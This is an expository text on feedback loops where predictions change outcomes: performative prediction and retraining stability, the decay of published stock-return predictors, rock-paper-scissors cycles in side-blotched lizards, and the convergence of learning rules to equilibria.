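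It also covers models that share an environment, such as several navigation apps whose recommendations together determine the traffic. An earlier convergence condition used a ratio for each app, its sensitivity times its smoothness divided by its curvature, and required the square root of the sum of the squared ratios to be below 1. One app with a ratio of 0.6 meets this condition, but four such apps don't, because their combined value is 1.2. Under the new theorem, the apps' joint history forms a stable mixture if each app has vanishing regret.

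Finding the mixture may take a long time. With one common method, a tenfold improvement in stability takes a hundred times as many deployments, and a large social media platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, a second paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), gives a method in which each tenfold improvement adds a roughly fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying them. That number is proportional to the number of model parameters, so at a few dozen deployments a year the method is practical for a model with ten parameters but not for one with a million. The paper also proves that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case.

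A simple argument shows that a stable mixture exists. Suppose a critic names a rival model, and the operator then chooses a mixture. The operator can always use the rival itself, which leaves the critic with nothing better to propose. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that a blend of two models never has a higher loss than the average of their losses), then by the minimax theorem of game theory the order of moves makes no difference. The operator can therefore also choose first and find a mixture that no rival beats by more than a tiny amount.

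The argument can fail if the loss is not convex. Suppose the outcome always equals the deployed model's prediction θ, and the loss is 1 − (outcome − prediction)², which is lower for predictions farther from the outcome. Every model has a loss of 1 on the data it produces. For any mixture of models, at least one of the fixed predictions 0 and 1 has an average loss at least 1/4 lower than the mixture's. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

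Even where the theorem applies, the learner's individual models may keep changing, and the operator has to keep drawing among them at random. Farina and Perdomo show that a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture can be replaced by a single model, with the mixture's average parameters, if the ratio from the classical condition is at most 1. In the threshold example, the average is about 1/2, which is not stable.

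A stable mixture can also be a bad one. Farina and Perdomo regard their result as explaining why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. These methods do prevent the loop in which engineers keep retraining because the last model no longer fits. But a bank that ends up predicting default for everyone, and is right every time, is also stable, and its engineers see no error that would prompt them to change the model.

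### Finding a single stable model

An operator may not want to make medical or lending decisions with a model drawn at random. If people's response is continuous and the loss has enough curvature, a single stable model exists, for the same reason that a correct price forecast does. But Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding this model is **PPAD-complete** once the ratio is slightly above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have solutions, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding them, and PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game.

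The difficulty begins very close to the threshold. For a required precision of 0.001, a ratio of about 1.07 is enough to cause it. It also arises in simple-looking problems with squared error, a linear response and parameters that each lie between 0 and 1.

The proof recasts other hard problems as retraining problems. Take a rule T that maps each model x to a model T(x), and suppose T has a fixed point that is hard to find. Suppose also that people respond to x so that the retrained model lies 1% of the way from x to T(x). Retraining then leaves x unchanged only if T(x) = x, so finding a stable model means finding a fixed point of T. The feedback need not be strong. If T stretches distances by at most a factor of five, the sensitivity is at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04.

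If a method learns about the response only by trying models and seeing what retraining returns, the number of tries it needs in the worst case can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, no matter how it chooses the models. This part of the result does not depend on any unproved assumption about computational complexity.

These are worst cases, and some related problems are easy. With one parameter and a continuous response, the ministry from the farm market could find its correct forecast by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the response is linear and the parameters have no upper or lower limits, finding a stable model requires only solving a set of linear equations. In the hard linear problems, each parameter may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so there are 3^d combinations for d parameters.

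An engineer can force the ratio below 1 by penalizing large parameters, which increases the curvature. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty can eliminate the equilibria that originally mattered.

### A signal the model does not influence

Hardt identifies a family of cases in which a penalty preserves something useful even when the feedback is strong. He assumes that part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model. For the video site, this could be the quality of a video. He writes the average watch time of video x as

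α f*(x) + β f(x)

where f*(x) is the quality, which he calls the **stable signal**, and α is its weight. The site's prediction is f(x), and β is the feedback coefficient. The engineers minimise squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. For each video, the best choice is then the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so the update is

new prediction = (α f*(x) + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

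Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so the predictions converge if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore produces convergence for any level of feedback. Partial adjustment could not do this in the farm market when positive feedback was above 1, because it changed only how fast the forecast moved, while a penalty also changes the target.

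Suppose video A has a quality of 3 and video B a quality of 1, with α = 1 and β = 1.5. The site starts with a bad guess and predicts 1 minute for A and 10 for B:

| Retrainings | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 2 | B, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 16 | 1.5 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 25 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 38.5 | 1.88 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 58.8 | 1.94 | 1.25 |

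Without the penalty, both predictions grow without bound and B, the worse video, always stays ahead. With the penalty, A overtakes B at the third retraining, and the predictions approach 2 and 0.67, proportional to the videos' qualities.

At the fixed point, the site predicts that visitors will watch A for 2 minutes, but they watch it for 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 6 minutes. This error is acceptable for a site that only needs to rank its videos, but not for a hospital that needs to know a patient's actual risk.

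This fixed point also differs from the original one, without the penalty. The original stable predictions solve f = 3 + 1.5f and f = 1 + 1.5f, which gives −6 and −2 minutes. They are formally stable, but no video has a negative watch time, and they put the two videos in the wrong order. Hardt gives a formula for converting the penalised predictions into the original ones, but it reverses their sign when β is above 1, and when β is exactly 1 there is no original fixed point.

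A penalty can even create a fixed point where none existed. In the threshold example, an engineer who retrains on the latest outcome with δ = 1 predicts half of it. If she starts at 0, the outcome is 1, so she moves to 1/2. The outcome there is also 1, so she stays at 1/2, which happens to be optimal. With δ = 2 she would settle at 1/3, with a loss of 0.44. Where the process settles therefore depends on both the engineer's choice of penalty and the world.

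The engineers can also work out the quality without waiting for convergence. With the penalty, the predictions for A go from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, so the second change is half the first. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5, and the update rule then gives α f* = 3. This works only if the quality and the feedback stay constant. If tastes also drift, both the drift and the feedback change the predictions, and three predictions are not enough to separate their effects.

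When only the ranking matters, the engineers can rescale the predictions after each round to keep their overall size the same. The ranking then approaches the ranking by quality, however strong the positive feedback is, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal. Strong feedback slows this down. If 90% of the response comes from the site's own ranking and 10% from quality, the error is guaranteed to fall by at least 10% a round, so reducing it tenfold can take about 22 rounds.

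Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote, with human text as the stable signal. If every new training set consists of 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% a round. If developers instead keep all the old text and add to it in the same proportions, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so it takes about a thousand rounds to halve. The calculation assumes that each model reproduces its training data perfectly, so a model trained only on its own output would never change. Actual models learn from limited samples, and other researchers have found that repeated training on generated text can make them lose rare material or degenerate in other ways.

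The ranking result also requires the feedback to be equally strong for every video. Suppose B has a striking thumbnail that raises its feedback coefficient to 2.75, while A's is still 1.5. With δ = 2, the predictions still converge, but B's fixed point is 1/(3 − 2.75) = 4 and A's is 2. The site permanently ranks the worse video first because visitors respond more to its promotion.

With no stable signal (α = 0) and equal feedback, the penalty shrinks all predictions towards zero in the same proportion, so retraining never changes their order. If the engineers rescale the predictions to keep them from vanishing, the site keeps showing visitors whatever ranking it started with.

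## Stock-market strategies that weaken after publication

An engineer who retrains a model usually knows that people have been responding to it, but an investor whose strategy stops making money often can't tell whether the market responded or the strategy never worked. Other traders may have found the same pattern and traded it away, or the pattern may have been a coincidence in old data. His losses look the same either way. If other traders removed the pattern, his way of finding strategies was sound and he needs a new strategy that nobody else has, but if the pattern was a coincidence, he should distrust his method.

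Finance journals published more than 200 such patterns between 1973 and 2016. Each study's data period and publication date are known, so researchers can check when the profits faded.

### How copying removes a profit

A **return predictor** is a currently known fact about a company that is associated with higher or lower future returns on its stock. A well-known example is the book-to-market ratio, the company's net worth according to its accounts divided by its stock-market value. Stocks with a high ratio have tended to have higher returns than stocks with a low one. To measure this difference, researchers typically rank all stocks by the ratio, buy the top fifth, and short the bottom fifth (borrow the shares, sell them, and buy them back later). Movements of the whole market largely cancel out in this long-short portfolio. If the top fifth falls by 2% in a month and the bottom fifth by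 3%, the portfolio gains 1%.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) report in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* that one version of this strategy earned 0.96% a month from 1963 to 1990, the period Eugene Fama and Kenneth French studied when they wrote about it in 1992. From 1991 to 2021 it earned 0.62% a month.

Suppose a neglected share sells for $100 and will be worth $110 in a year. Someone who buys it now gains 10%. If traders who have read about the ratio buy first and push the price up to $106, the next buyer gains only 3.8%, and at $110 the gain is zero. Their short selling likewise pushes down the prices of overpriced shares. This is negative feedback, as in the farm market, because a forecast of high returns lowers those returns once traders invest enough money based on it. Someone who bought at $100 has already gained 6% from the copiers' buying, so a strategy's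 record can look best while its remaining returns are shrinking.

### How luck produces a predictor

Researchers judge a predictor by its t-statistic, the average return divided by the typical error that chance would cause in that average. By convention, a value above 2 or below -2 counts as significant. About one in 20 useless predictors passes this test by chance, so anyone who tests enough of them will find some that pass.

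Chen and his co-authors did this deliberately, using 3,160 long-short portfolios formed from the letters in stocks' ticker symbols. They kept the portfolios with t-statistics above 2 in the years that published studies had covered. After those years, the selected portfolios earned about zero on average. Investors' trading had not eliminated the profits, since there had never been a reason to expect ticker letters to predict returns.

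The two explanations imply different timing for the decline. A lucky result should disappear as soon as the sample ends, because luck in an old sample does not carry over into new months. A decline caused by traders should come mostly later, because they can respond only once they know about the predictor, and most of them learn about it after the sample ends.

### Before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this difference. They rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies and followed them through three periods, with data up to 2013:

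| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The simple averages imply declines of 31% and 55%. The figures of 26% and 58% come from a regression that pools all the months and compares each predictor with its own earlier level.

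If the predictors had been pure luck, both declines would have been 100%. If they had been entirely real and publication had led traders to correct every mispriced stock, the first decline would have been zero and the second 100%. The actual figures lie between these extremes, and McLean and Pontiff split them as follows:

decline before publication = luck + early trading = 26%
decline after publication = luck + early trading + later trading = 58%

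Early trading can only make the first decline larger, so luck accounts for at most 26 percentage points. Traders who knew about the predictor therefore removed at least the remaining 32 points.

This reasoning assumes that the effect of luck disappears completely at the end of the sample, which is reasonable unless the original researchers chose their end dates to flatter the results. McLean and Pontiff found little sign of that, as returns in the first twelve months after the samples were about the same as before. The luck explanation, however, predicts an immediate drop, which those twelve months don't show, although estimates for such short periods are noisy. The reasoning also assumes that the 26% is roughly right. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that its margin of error is wide enough for luck to account for anything from 0 to 46%.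 In a 2013 draft that used 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the two declines at about 10% and 35%.

Finally, nothing else may have reduced returns around the time of publication, and this is the assumption that later researchers have disputed most.

McLean and Pontiff also looked for evidence that investors were trading on the predictors. Before publication, short sellers were already somewhat more active in the stocks that a strategy based on a predictor would sell than in those it would buy. The gap, measured as a share of the companies' stock, was 0.14 percentage points in the original samples and grew by 0.32 points after publication. Trading volume in the portfolios rose too. An unpublished predictor's returns tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished predictors, but after publication this link almost vanished and the returns moved with those of other published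 predictors instead. This is what one would expect if the same funds were trading all the published portfolios, and luck doesn't explain it.

They also found that the predictors with the highest original returns lost the most afterwards. This finding is less helpful because it would happen both if traders went for the largest profits and if the highest returns contained the most luck.

### Unpublished patterns faded too

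Trading became much cheaper during these decades. US exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions in 2001, and computers began doing much of the trading. So a predictor published in 1995 could have stopped being profitable around 2005 even if nobody had read the article.

McLean and Pontiff tried to remove such effects by subtracting the average return of all predictors in each month, which cancels any decline they share. Returns after publication were still 53% lower. But Chen and colleagues' results, from data up to 2022, suggest that publication matters less than this implies. For each published study, they searched 29,000 simple ratios of accounting figures for those with t-statistics above 2 in the years the study covered, and found about 6,000. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mechanically selected ratios kept 51%.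 Ratios that had little in common with earlier published predictors did about as well, provided their original record was stronger than the published predictor's.

The ratios' decline does not seem to be luck either. Chen and his co-authors took the accounting ratios that had predicted returns best from 1963 to 1980, before journals had published most of the ideas behind them. Their average returns did not fall from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were only about 40% of their original size. When Chen and his co-authors added a term for the years after 2004 to another regression, the general drop at the end of the sample disappeared for predictors that the original papers had not attributed to risk. They were checking a different result, and the regression has no separate term for publication, so it does not directly compare publication and the calendar date as explanations. It does suggest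 that the calendar date matters more than McLean and Pontiff's estimates imply.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a 2021 study of 72 predictors, found that the publication date was the best guide to how much a strategy would weaken, and that measures of how easily traders could exploit it added little. Strategies published later may weaken more because more traders were ready to respond, or because researchers had already tried the obvious ideas and were finding more coincidences.

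Most likely, the market did respond, but journal articles were only one of the ways traders learned what to trade. Falling trading costs were partly a drift in the environment, but somebody still had to trade on the pattern for prices to move.

Returns have fallen even for predictors attributed to risk. If a stock pays more on average because it is riskier, reading about it should give investors no reason to buy more of it, at least if they have rational expectations and already knew the risk. Chen and his co-authors read the original papers and found that they explained 36 of 199 predictors by risk. Returns on these fell by 71% after the sample period, against 42% for the others. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant, but the fall in the risk group is clear. Either the papers mistook pricing errors for rewards for risk, or the risks changed.

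### Other countries and earlier years

A predictor that works only by coincidence in American data should not also work in Japan or Germany. *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets. In the United States, returns from trading on the predictors fell by 38% after the original sample and by 62% after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's figures. Jacobs and Müller found no reliable decline after publication in any of the other 38 markets. With all stocks weighted equally, average returns in those markets were 0.37% to 0.48% a month during the original sample periods and 0.42% to 0.56% after publication, depending on how the countries were combined.

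These results are strong evidence that the original returns were not just luck. The foreign returns after the original sample periods come from different companies and different years, yet they were still about two thirds as large as the original American ones. They fit less easily with the explanation that publication weakens a strategy, because a fund manager in London can read the same journals as one in New York. Jacobs and Müller think that barriers between national markets keep traders out. When they looked only at large companies and at predictors that had been about equally profitable at home and abroad, again weighting all stocks equally, returns after publication fell by 76% to 82% in the United States and by 25% to 38% elsewhere. The gap between the United States and other countries was narrower in this comparison but remained, and Jacobs and Müller infer the barriers from it.

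Traders can't respond to research before it is done, so a real predictor that trading later eroded should have worked before its original sample as well as during it. Jacobs and Müller cite Linnainmaa and Roberts, who tested 36 American predictors based on accounting data and found that average returns, adjusted for market risk, were about 60% lower both before and after the original samples. Linnainmaa and Roberts concluded that the original results were largely a product of searching the data. Their test assumes that a real pattern would already have existed in the earlier years, which may not hold if the market changed over time. Even so, it is the best evidence for the luck explanation among these studies, and it conflicts with the foreign results.

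### What counts as a failed replication

Hou, Xue and Zhang reported in 2020 that most predictors fail to replicate. *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)*, a blog essay on the dispute, puts the failure rate at 65% of 452 predictors, where failure means a t-statistic below 1.96. It attributes much of this to microcaps, the smallest companies, which make up about 61% of stocks but only 3% of the market's value. Many original studies weighted every stock equally, so microcaps dominated their results.

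Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) disagree. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, they estimated the predictors together instead of judging each one alone, and found that most replicate and also hold up in a new data set covering 93 countries. A summary of the paper by the investment firm Alpha Architect, *Factors are global respectable and repeatable*, gives the share as 82%.

Part of the disagreement is about which strategies to count. Chen and Zimmermann found that only about 26% of the strategies tested by Hou, Xue and Zhang had been clearly significant in the original papers. If a strategy wasn't significant originally, finding it insignificant again isn't a failure to replicate. When Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods closely, their t-statistics for 207 predictors matched the published ones on average, and 74 of them were above 4. A useless predictor reaches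 4 by chance only about once in 16,000 tries. They conclude that luck accounts for 10% to 15% of the returns in the original samples, well below McLean and Pontiff's upper limit of 26%.

A predictor can pass such a test and still be useless to a large pension fund, which can't put much money into tiny companies. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, combined the two issues. For about 200 published predictors, they calculated the median monthly return in hundredths of a percentage point, which investors call basis points. Their "larger stocks" are those among the 3,000 largest that also fall within the top 90% of market value:

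| | All stocks | Larger stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

A return of 7 basis points a month is a little under 1% a year before trading costs, and it may be almost entirely due to chance. If every predictor's true return were zero, their t-statistics would still vary by chance, with a variance of 1. Among larger stocks since 2006, the variance was 1.09. Chen and Welch use the excess over 1 to estimate how much of each return is real, which reduces the best predictor's return from 66 basis points a month to 6.

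Chen and Welch describe the predictors as real discoveries that traders have largely used up, because the predictors performed much better in earlier data. Someone who saw only these recent data would conclude that they had never worked. The calculations cover standard portfolios rebuilt every month, so they don't show whether investors can still profit by combining predictors or by changing their holdings as conditions change.

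### Why some advantage has to remain

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that, in equilibrium, prices can't reflect everything that anyone could find out about companies when information is costly. If traders copied every profitable strategy until no profit was left, prices would contain all that information. A trader who paid for research would then do no better than one who simply looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did research, prices would contain none of the information, and the first trader to do some would make a large profit.

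An example shows where the process can stop. Suppose a share is $10 below its true value if nobody studies the company, and n researchers, each buying one share, reduce the gap to 10/(1 + n) dollars. Research costs each of them $2. With three researchers the gap is $2.50, so each makes 50 cents after costs and a fourth has reason to join. With four the gap is exactly $2 and they break even. A fifth would reduce it to $1.67 and everyone would lose money. If better computers cut the cost of research to 50 cents, 19 researchers can break even and the gap shrinks to 50 cents, but it reaches zero only if research is free.

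In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some people also have to trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash for a house. Otherwise, others could work out what the researchers know from the price alone, and the researchers could not recover their costs. This random trading hides part of the researchers' information, and the people who do it pay, on average, for the research.

The argument implies that people who keep searching retain an advantage before costs, and that for the last researcher to join, this advantage only just covers the cost of the research. Anyone who can do the same research for less keeps the difference. A strategy published in a journal costs almost nothing to find, so its return should fall until it roughly covers trading costs and compensates for risk. The evidence on published predictors roughly fits this. Chen and Welch cite calculations by Chen and Velikov for 204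 predictors, using all stocks after 2005. The average return after trading costs was about −1 basis point a month with the original methods and 4 with the cheapest way of trading. McLean and Pontiff likewise found that returns after publication were higher for portfolios of stocks that were expensive or risky to trade.

In the example, the gap between price and value converges to $2, but it stays there only while four people keep paying for research that earns them nothing extra. If all four decide the strategy no longer works and drop it, the gap returns to $10.

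## Rock, paper, scissors in lizards and in learning rules

A stock-market strategy becomes less profitable as investors copy it, and the copying stops once the remaining profit only covers the costs. Some contests have no such stopping point. When one strategy becomes common, a second strategy that beats it spreads. A third then spreads by beating the second, and the first can then spread again because it beats the third. A contest is **intransitive** if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. No single strategy is best, because the right choice depends on what competitors are using now.

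Keeping whatever wins does not reliably lead to improvement in such a contest. A player who switches from scissors to rock, then to paper, then back to scissors has beaten her previous choice each time, yet she ends with the one she started with.

### Three kinds of male lizard

On rocky outcrops near Los Banos, California, male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive, and they push blue males aside and hold large territories with more females than they can watch. Yellow males hold no territory, but they look like females and slip into the orange males' territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely, which leaves yellow males few chances. Orange therefore beats blue, yellow beats orange, and blue beats yellow.

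Sinervo and Lively were the first to describe this as a game, in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996). Lively told The New York Times (2026) that they were puzzling over their data in a coffee shop when Sinervo jumped up and shouted the game's name. Their counts ran from 1990 to 1995, according to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, a later paper on the mathematics of such contests. Over those six years, the shares of the three types rose and fell as the model predicted. Each type could spread when rare and be displaced by another when common.

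Six years cover little more than one cycle, so they are weak evidence that the pattern repeats. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) reports oscillations of four to five years in a much longer record from the same site. Few of these lizards survive to a second breeding season, so each oscillation lasts four or five generations.

As an experiment in the longer study, the researchers stocked three more outcrops with laboratory-bred lizards in 1999, so that a different colour was most common on each. If the types' success depends on how common each one is, the new populations should have started at different points of the cycle. They did, but within ten generations all four populations were cycling roughly in step.

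### The replicator equation

The standard equation for such changes is the **replicator equation**:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is type i's share of the population, and f_i is its payoff against the current mix. This payoff is the average of what type i earns against each type, weighted by the types' shares. For animals, the payoff is reproductive success. The population's average payoff is f̄, so the bracket is type i's advantage over the average. That advantage is multiplied by x_i because every member of the type reproduces. With the same advantage, a type with a share of 0.4 gains four times as much as a type with a share of 0.1.

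A type with a share of zero stays at zero. The equation can describe a responding environment with a fixed list of strategies, but it never adds a strategy to the list.

Suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock wins against scissors and loses to paper, so its payoff is s − p. The average payoff is zero, because every win is another player's loss. The three equations are then

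dr/dt = r(s − p)
dp/dt = p(r − s)
ds/dt = s(p − r)

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. For the product r × p × s, this sum is

(s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0

So the product of the three shares never changes. If the population starts with 0.5 rock, 0.25 paper and 0.25 scissors, the product is 0.03125 and stays there. Equal shares would give a product of 1/27, or about 0.037, so the population can never reach them. Nor can any type die out, since the product would then be zero. The population has to keep moving along a closed loop:

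| Time | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 3.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5.6 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 11.3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Equal shares are the Nash equilibrium of this game, and a population that starts there stays there. Populations that start elsewhere circle the equilibrium instead of converging to it, and those that start farther away travel round larger loops.

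### Spiralling in and spiralling out

The closed loop depends on wins and losses being exactly equal. Suppose instead that the winner gains a and the loser loses b. The growth rate of the product is then

½(a − b) × [(r − p)² + (p − s)² + (s − r)²]

The part in square brackets is positive unless the shares are all equal, so the sign of a − b determines whether the product rises or falls. If a win adds more than a loss takes away, the product rises towards 1/27 and the population spirals in to equal shares. If a loss takes away more than a win adds, the product falls and the population spirals out, coming close to all rock, then all paper, then all scissors, and staying longer each time. In a finite population, one type will eventually die out when its share is low. If that type is scissors, paper then beats rock and takes over.

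Only the differences between payoffs against the same opponent affect the shares. A win and a loss therefore have to be measured against what a type earns from meeting its own kind. Friedman and his co-authors estimated these payoffs for the lizards with a version of the equation that moves one generation at a time:

new share = old share × (payoff of the type / average payoff)

Earlier estimates counted only how many offspring a male sired, and gave a slow inward spiral. Friedman and colleagues also counted whether the sons survived to adulthood, and found that each type does worst against its own kind. Even the loser of a contest between two colours does better than a male surrounded by males of his own colour. In the formula, a is positive and b is negative, so the inward pull is strong. With average weather and population density, a population that starts with at least a tenth of each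 colour would come within sampling error of the equilibrium in five to eight years at most. The equilibrium is about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow.

The real populations kept oscillating because conditions were never average for long. Hot spells and crowding change the payoffs and so move the equilibrium. In many years it moved so far that one colour would have died out if those conditions had lasted. The populations were following "an erratic moving target", and since the four outcrops have nearly the same weather, this explains how their cycles became synchronised. The cycle in nature seems to be partly a response to the lizards' own strategies and partly a response to changing conditions.

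The payoff estimates are less secure than the counts because the model behind them assumed that each colour has its own gene variant. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants. All 44 orange males in their sample had two copies of the orange variant, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue variant. Yellow males have no variant of their own, and roughly 91% of them carry the blue one. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant becomes a yellow sneaker if he fails to win a territory. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the season when a territory becomes vacant.

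Fourteen years of surveys support this. Blue and yellow rose and fell together while orange moved the opposite way, which looks more like a swing between orange and the other two than a rotation through all three colours. In one version of the new model, the cycle takes six generations, close to the five years seen in the field, compared with 44 generations in the old three-variant model.

Flexibility also makes populations less likely to lose a variant. Corl and colleagues simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations. With three fixed, inherited strategies, 91% of the populations lost a variant. That fell to 3% when 40% of the males with the blue variant became yellow, and to zero when the split between blue and yellow was always the best one for the current number of orange males.

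A species can have three colour types that don't play rock, paper, scissors. The European wall lizard has colour types, but *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* found no evidence that they differ in social and sexual behaviour or in how they use space. In that species, a new white-throated type has recently upset a balance among the colours that had lasted about a million years, according to an editor's summary published with the paper by Corl et al. The replicator equation could not have predicted this, because the white type's share was zero and the equation keeps a share of zero at zero.

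### Learners on the same loop

The equation also describes a player who is learning. Let r, p and s be the probabilities that she chooses rock, paper and scissors, and suppose she keeps shifting probability towards the actions that would have done better than her average. If two such players start with the same probabilities and play each other, each faces the same mix as a member of the population did, so both repeat the loop in the table forever.

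Yet neither has any lasting regret. Dividing the equation for rock by r gives the growth rate of r, which is rock's payoff minus the player's own. Adding this up from the start to time T gives

ln r(T) − ln r(0) = total payoff of always playing rock − total payoff earned

The right-hand side is the player's regret for not having always played rock. A probability can't exceed 1, so ln r(T) is at most zero, and the regret is at most ln(1/r(0)). For an action that starts at 0.25, this bound is about 1.39 however long the game lasts, so the regret per unit of time shrinks towards zero. The calculation requires no assumptions about the opponent, so the bound holds against anyone. On the loop, total regret never exceeds 0.69, and it returns to zero at the end of each cycle.

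Her average behaviour converges as well. Over a full cycle, r returns to its starting value, so the average of s − p is zero, and scissors and paper have the same average share. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so each action's average share is one third. These averages match the Nash equilibrium, although the players never play it.

The same holds in any two-player zero-sum game. If both players' regret per round is at most ε, neither could gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of average strategies. In other games the guarantee is weaker. The history of play approaches a **coarse correlated equilibrium**, a probability distribution over combinations of moves such that no player would gain by committing to one action in advance. The stable mixtures of prediction models that Farina and Perdomo studied give a similar guarantee for a similar reason.

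Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, review how the play underlying these averages behaves. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) found that play cycles in zero-sum games under a broad family of learning rules with vanishing regret. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed that play can even move away from the equilibrium while the averages converge. Other researchers have found chaotic play whose averages converge.

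The players move away from the equal mix when they adjust in rounds instead of continuously. A common rule, **multiplicative weights**, multiplies the probability of each action after every round by 1 + (step × payoff), then rescales the probabilities if needed to make them add up to 1. With a step of 1 and the usual start of 0.5 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.25 for scissors, the payoffs are 0, 0.25 and −0.25, so the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.3125 and 0.1875. Their product has fallen from 0.03125 to 0.0293. It will keep falling because the three multipliers average 1, and numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal. Paper peaks at 63%, then scissors at 83%, and by the fifteenth round both players choose rock 98% of the time.

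Smaller steps stabilised the farm market, but here they only slow the outward spiral, because the product still falls in every round.

### What the player lives with

Whether this is a problem depends on what the player wants. If she cares only about her total winnings against the same opponent, the average is enough. She and her opponent break even over the loop, and no fixed action would have earned her more than a trivial amount.

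But each day she has to play her current strategy. If a stranger joins when she is choosing rock 98% of the time, he can play paper and win nearly every round, even if she chose rock a third of the time on average over the past year. A company that deploys its latest model is in the same position, as is a lizard population in which yellow has averaged a fifth over fifty years but is down to two males this spring.

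The average strategy is good enough for a player only if she plays it. A programmer training a card-playing program can save the program's strategies as it learns, average them, and use the average instead of the last one. A trader whose strategies have each cost real money can't go back and spread his bets evenly over them. He can use the average from now on if he kept a record of his strategies and the game has stayed the same.

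### A game whose equilibria form a ring

Milionis and colleagues proved that, in some games, no learning rule of a very general kind converges to the Nash equilibria in a certain strict sense. Replacing a rule that cycles with a better one therefore cannot always produce convergence in that sense. This challenges an argument economists often use to defend the Nash equilibrium as a prediction, which is that players will eventually reach it.

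Their theorem covers "any dynamics", meaning any rule that determines the players' next mixed strategies from their current ones alone, provided that a slight change in the current strategies never makes the next ones jump. Time can be continuous or divided into rounds. The players don't have to learn separately or even pursue their own payoffs, so the theorem also covers a coach who knows the whole game and sets both players' strategies. It doesn't cover rules that use random draws or remember earlier play.

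The proof uses a variant of rock, paper, scissors that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986. Each player has three actions, and the payoffs (row player first) are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Row 1 against column 1 is an equilibrium. The column player would do equally well with column 3, and row 1 against column 3 is also an equilibrium, as is row 1 against any mixture of the two columns. Against column 3, the row player can switch to row 2 without losing anything, and so on. The equilibria form a closed ring with six straight sides.

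The set of all possible pairs of strategies, however, is a solid without a hole. A rule that drew every starting point smoothly on to the ring and kept nothing else in place would shrink the solid on to the ring. That is impossible for the same reason that nobody can pull a drumhead on to its rim without tearing it. Some points must therefore stay away from the ring, or the rule must fail in some other way.

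The theorem still applies to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching, if ε is small enough. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Milionis and his co-authors calculated that these equilibria still surround a hole when ε is 0.09. The hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12, and the theorem applies up to that point. It also applies to games whose payoffs differ slightly from these.

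### How much the theorem rules out

Whether the players converge depends heavily on what convergence means. If they choose one equilibrium on the ring and move straight toward it from any starting point, stopping if they meet another equilibrium on the way, they always reach an equilibrium. Most people would call this convergence.

The theorem has a stronger requirement, that the recurrent points be exactly the equilibria. Here a point counts as recurrent if the players can return to it with the help of errors along the way, however small those errors have to be. The straight-line rule fails this requirement. Every point on the ring is a rest point, so tiny errors could push the players along the ring to the far side and then off it, and the rule would take them back across the middle.

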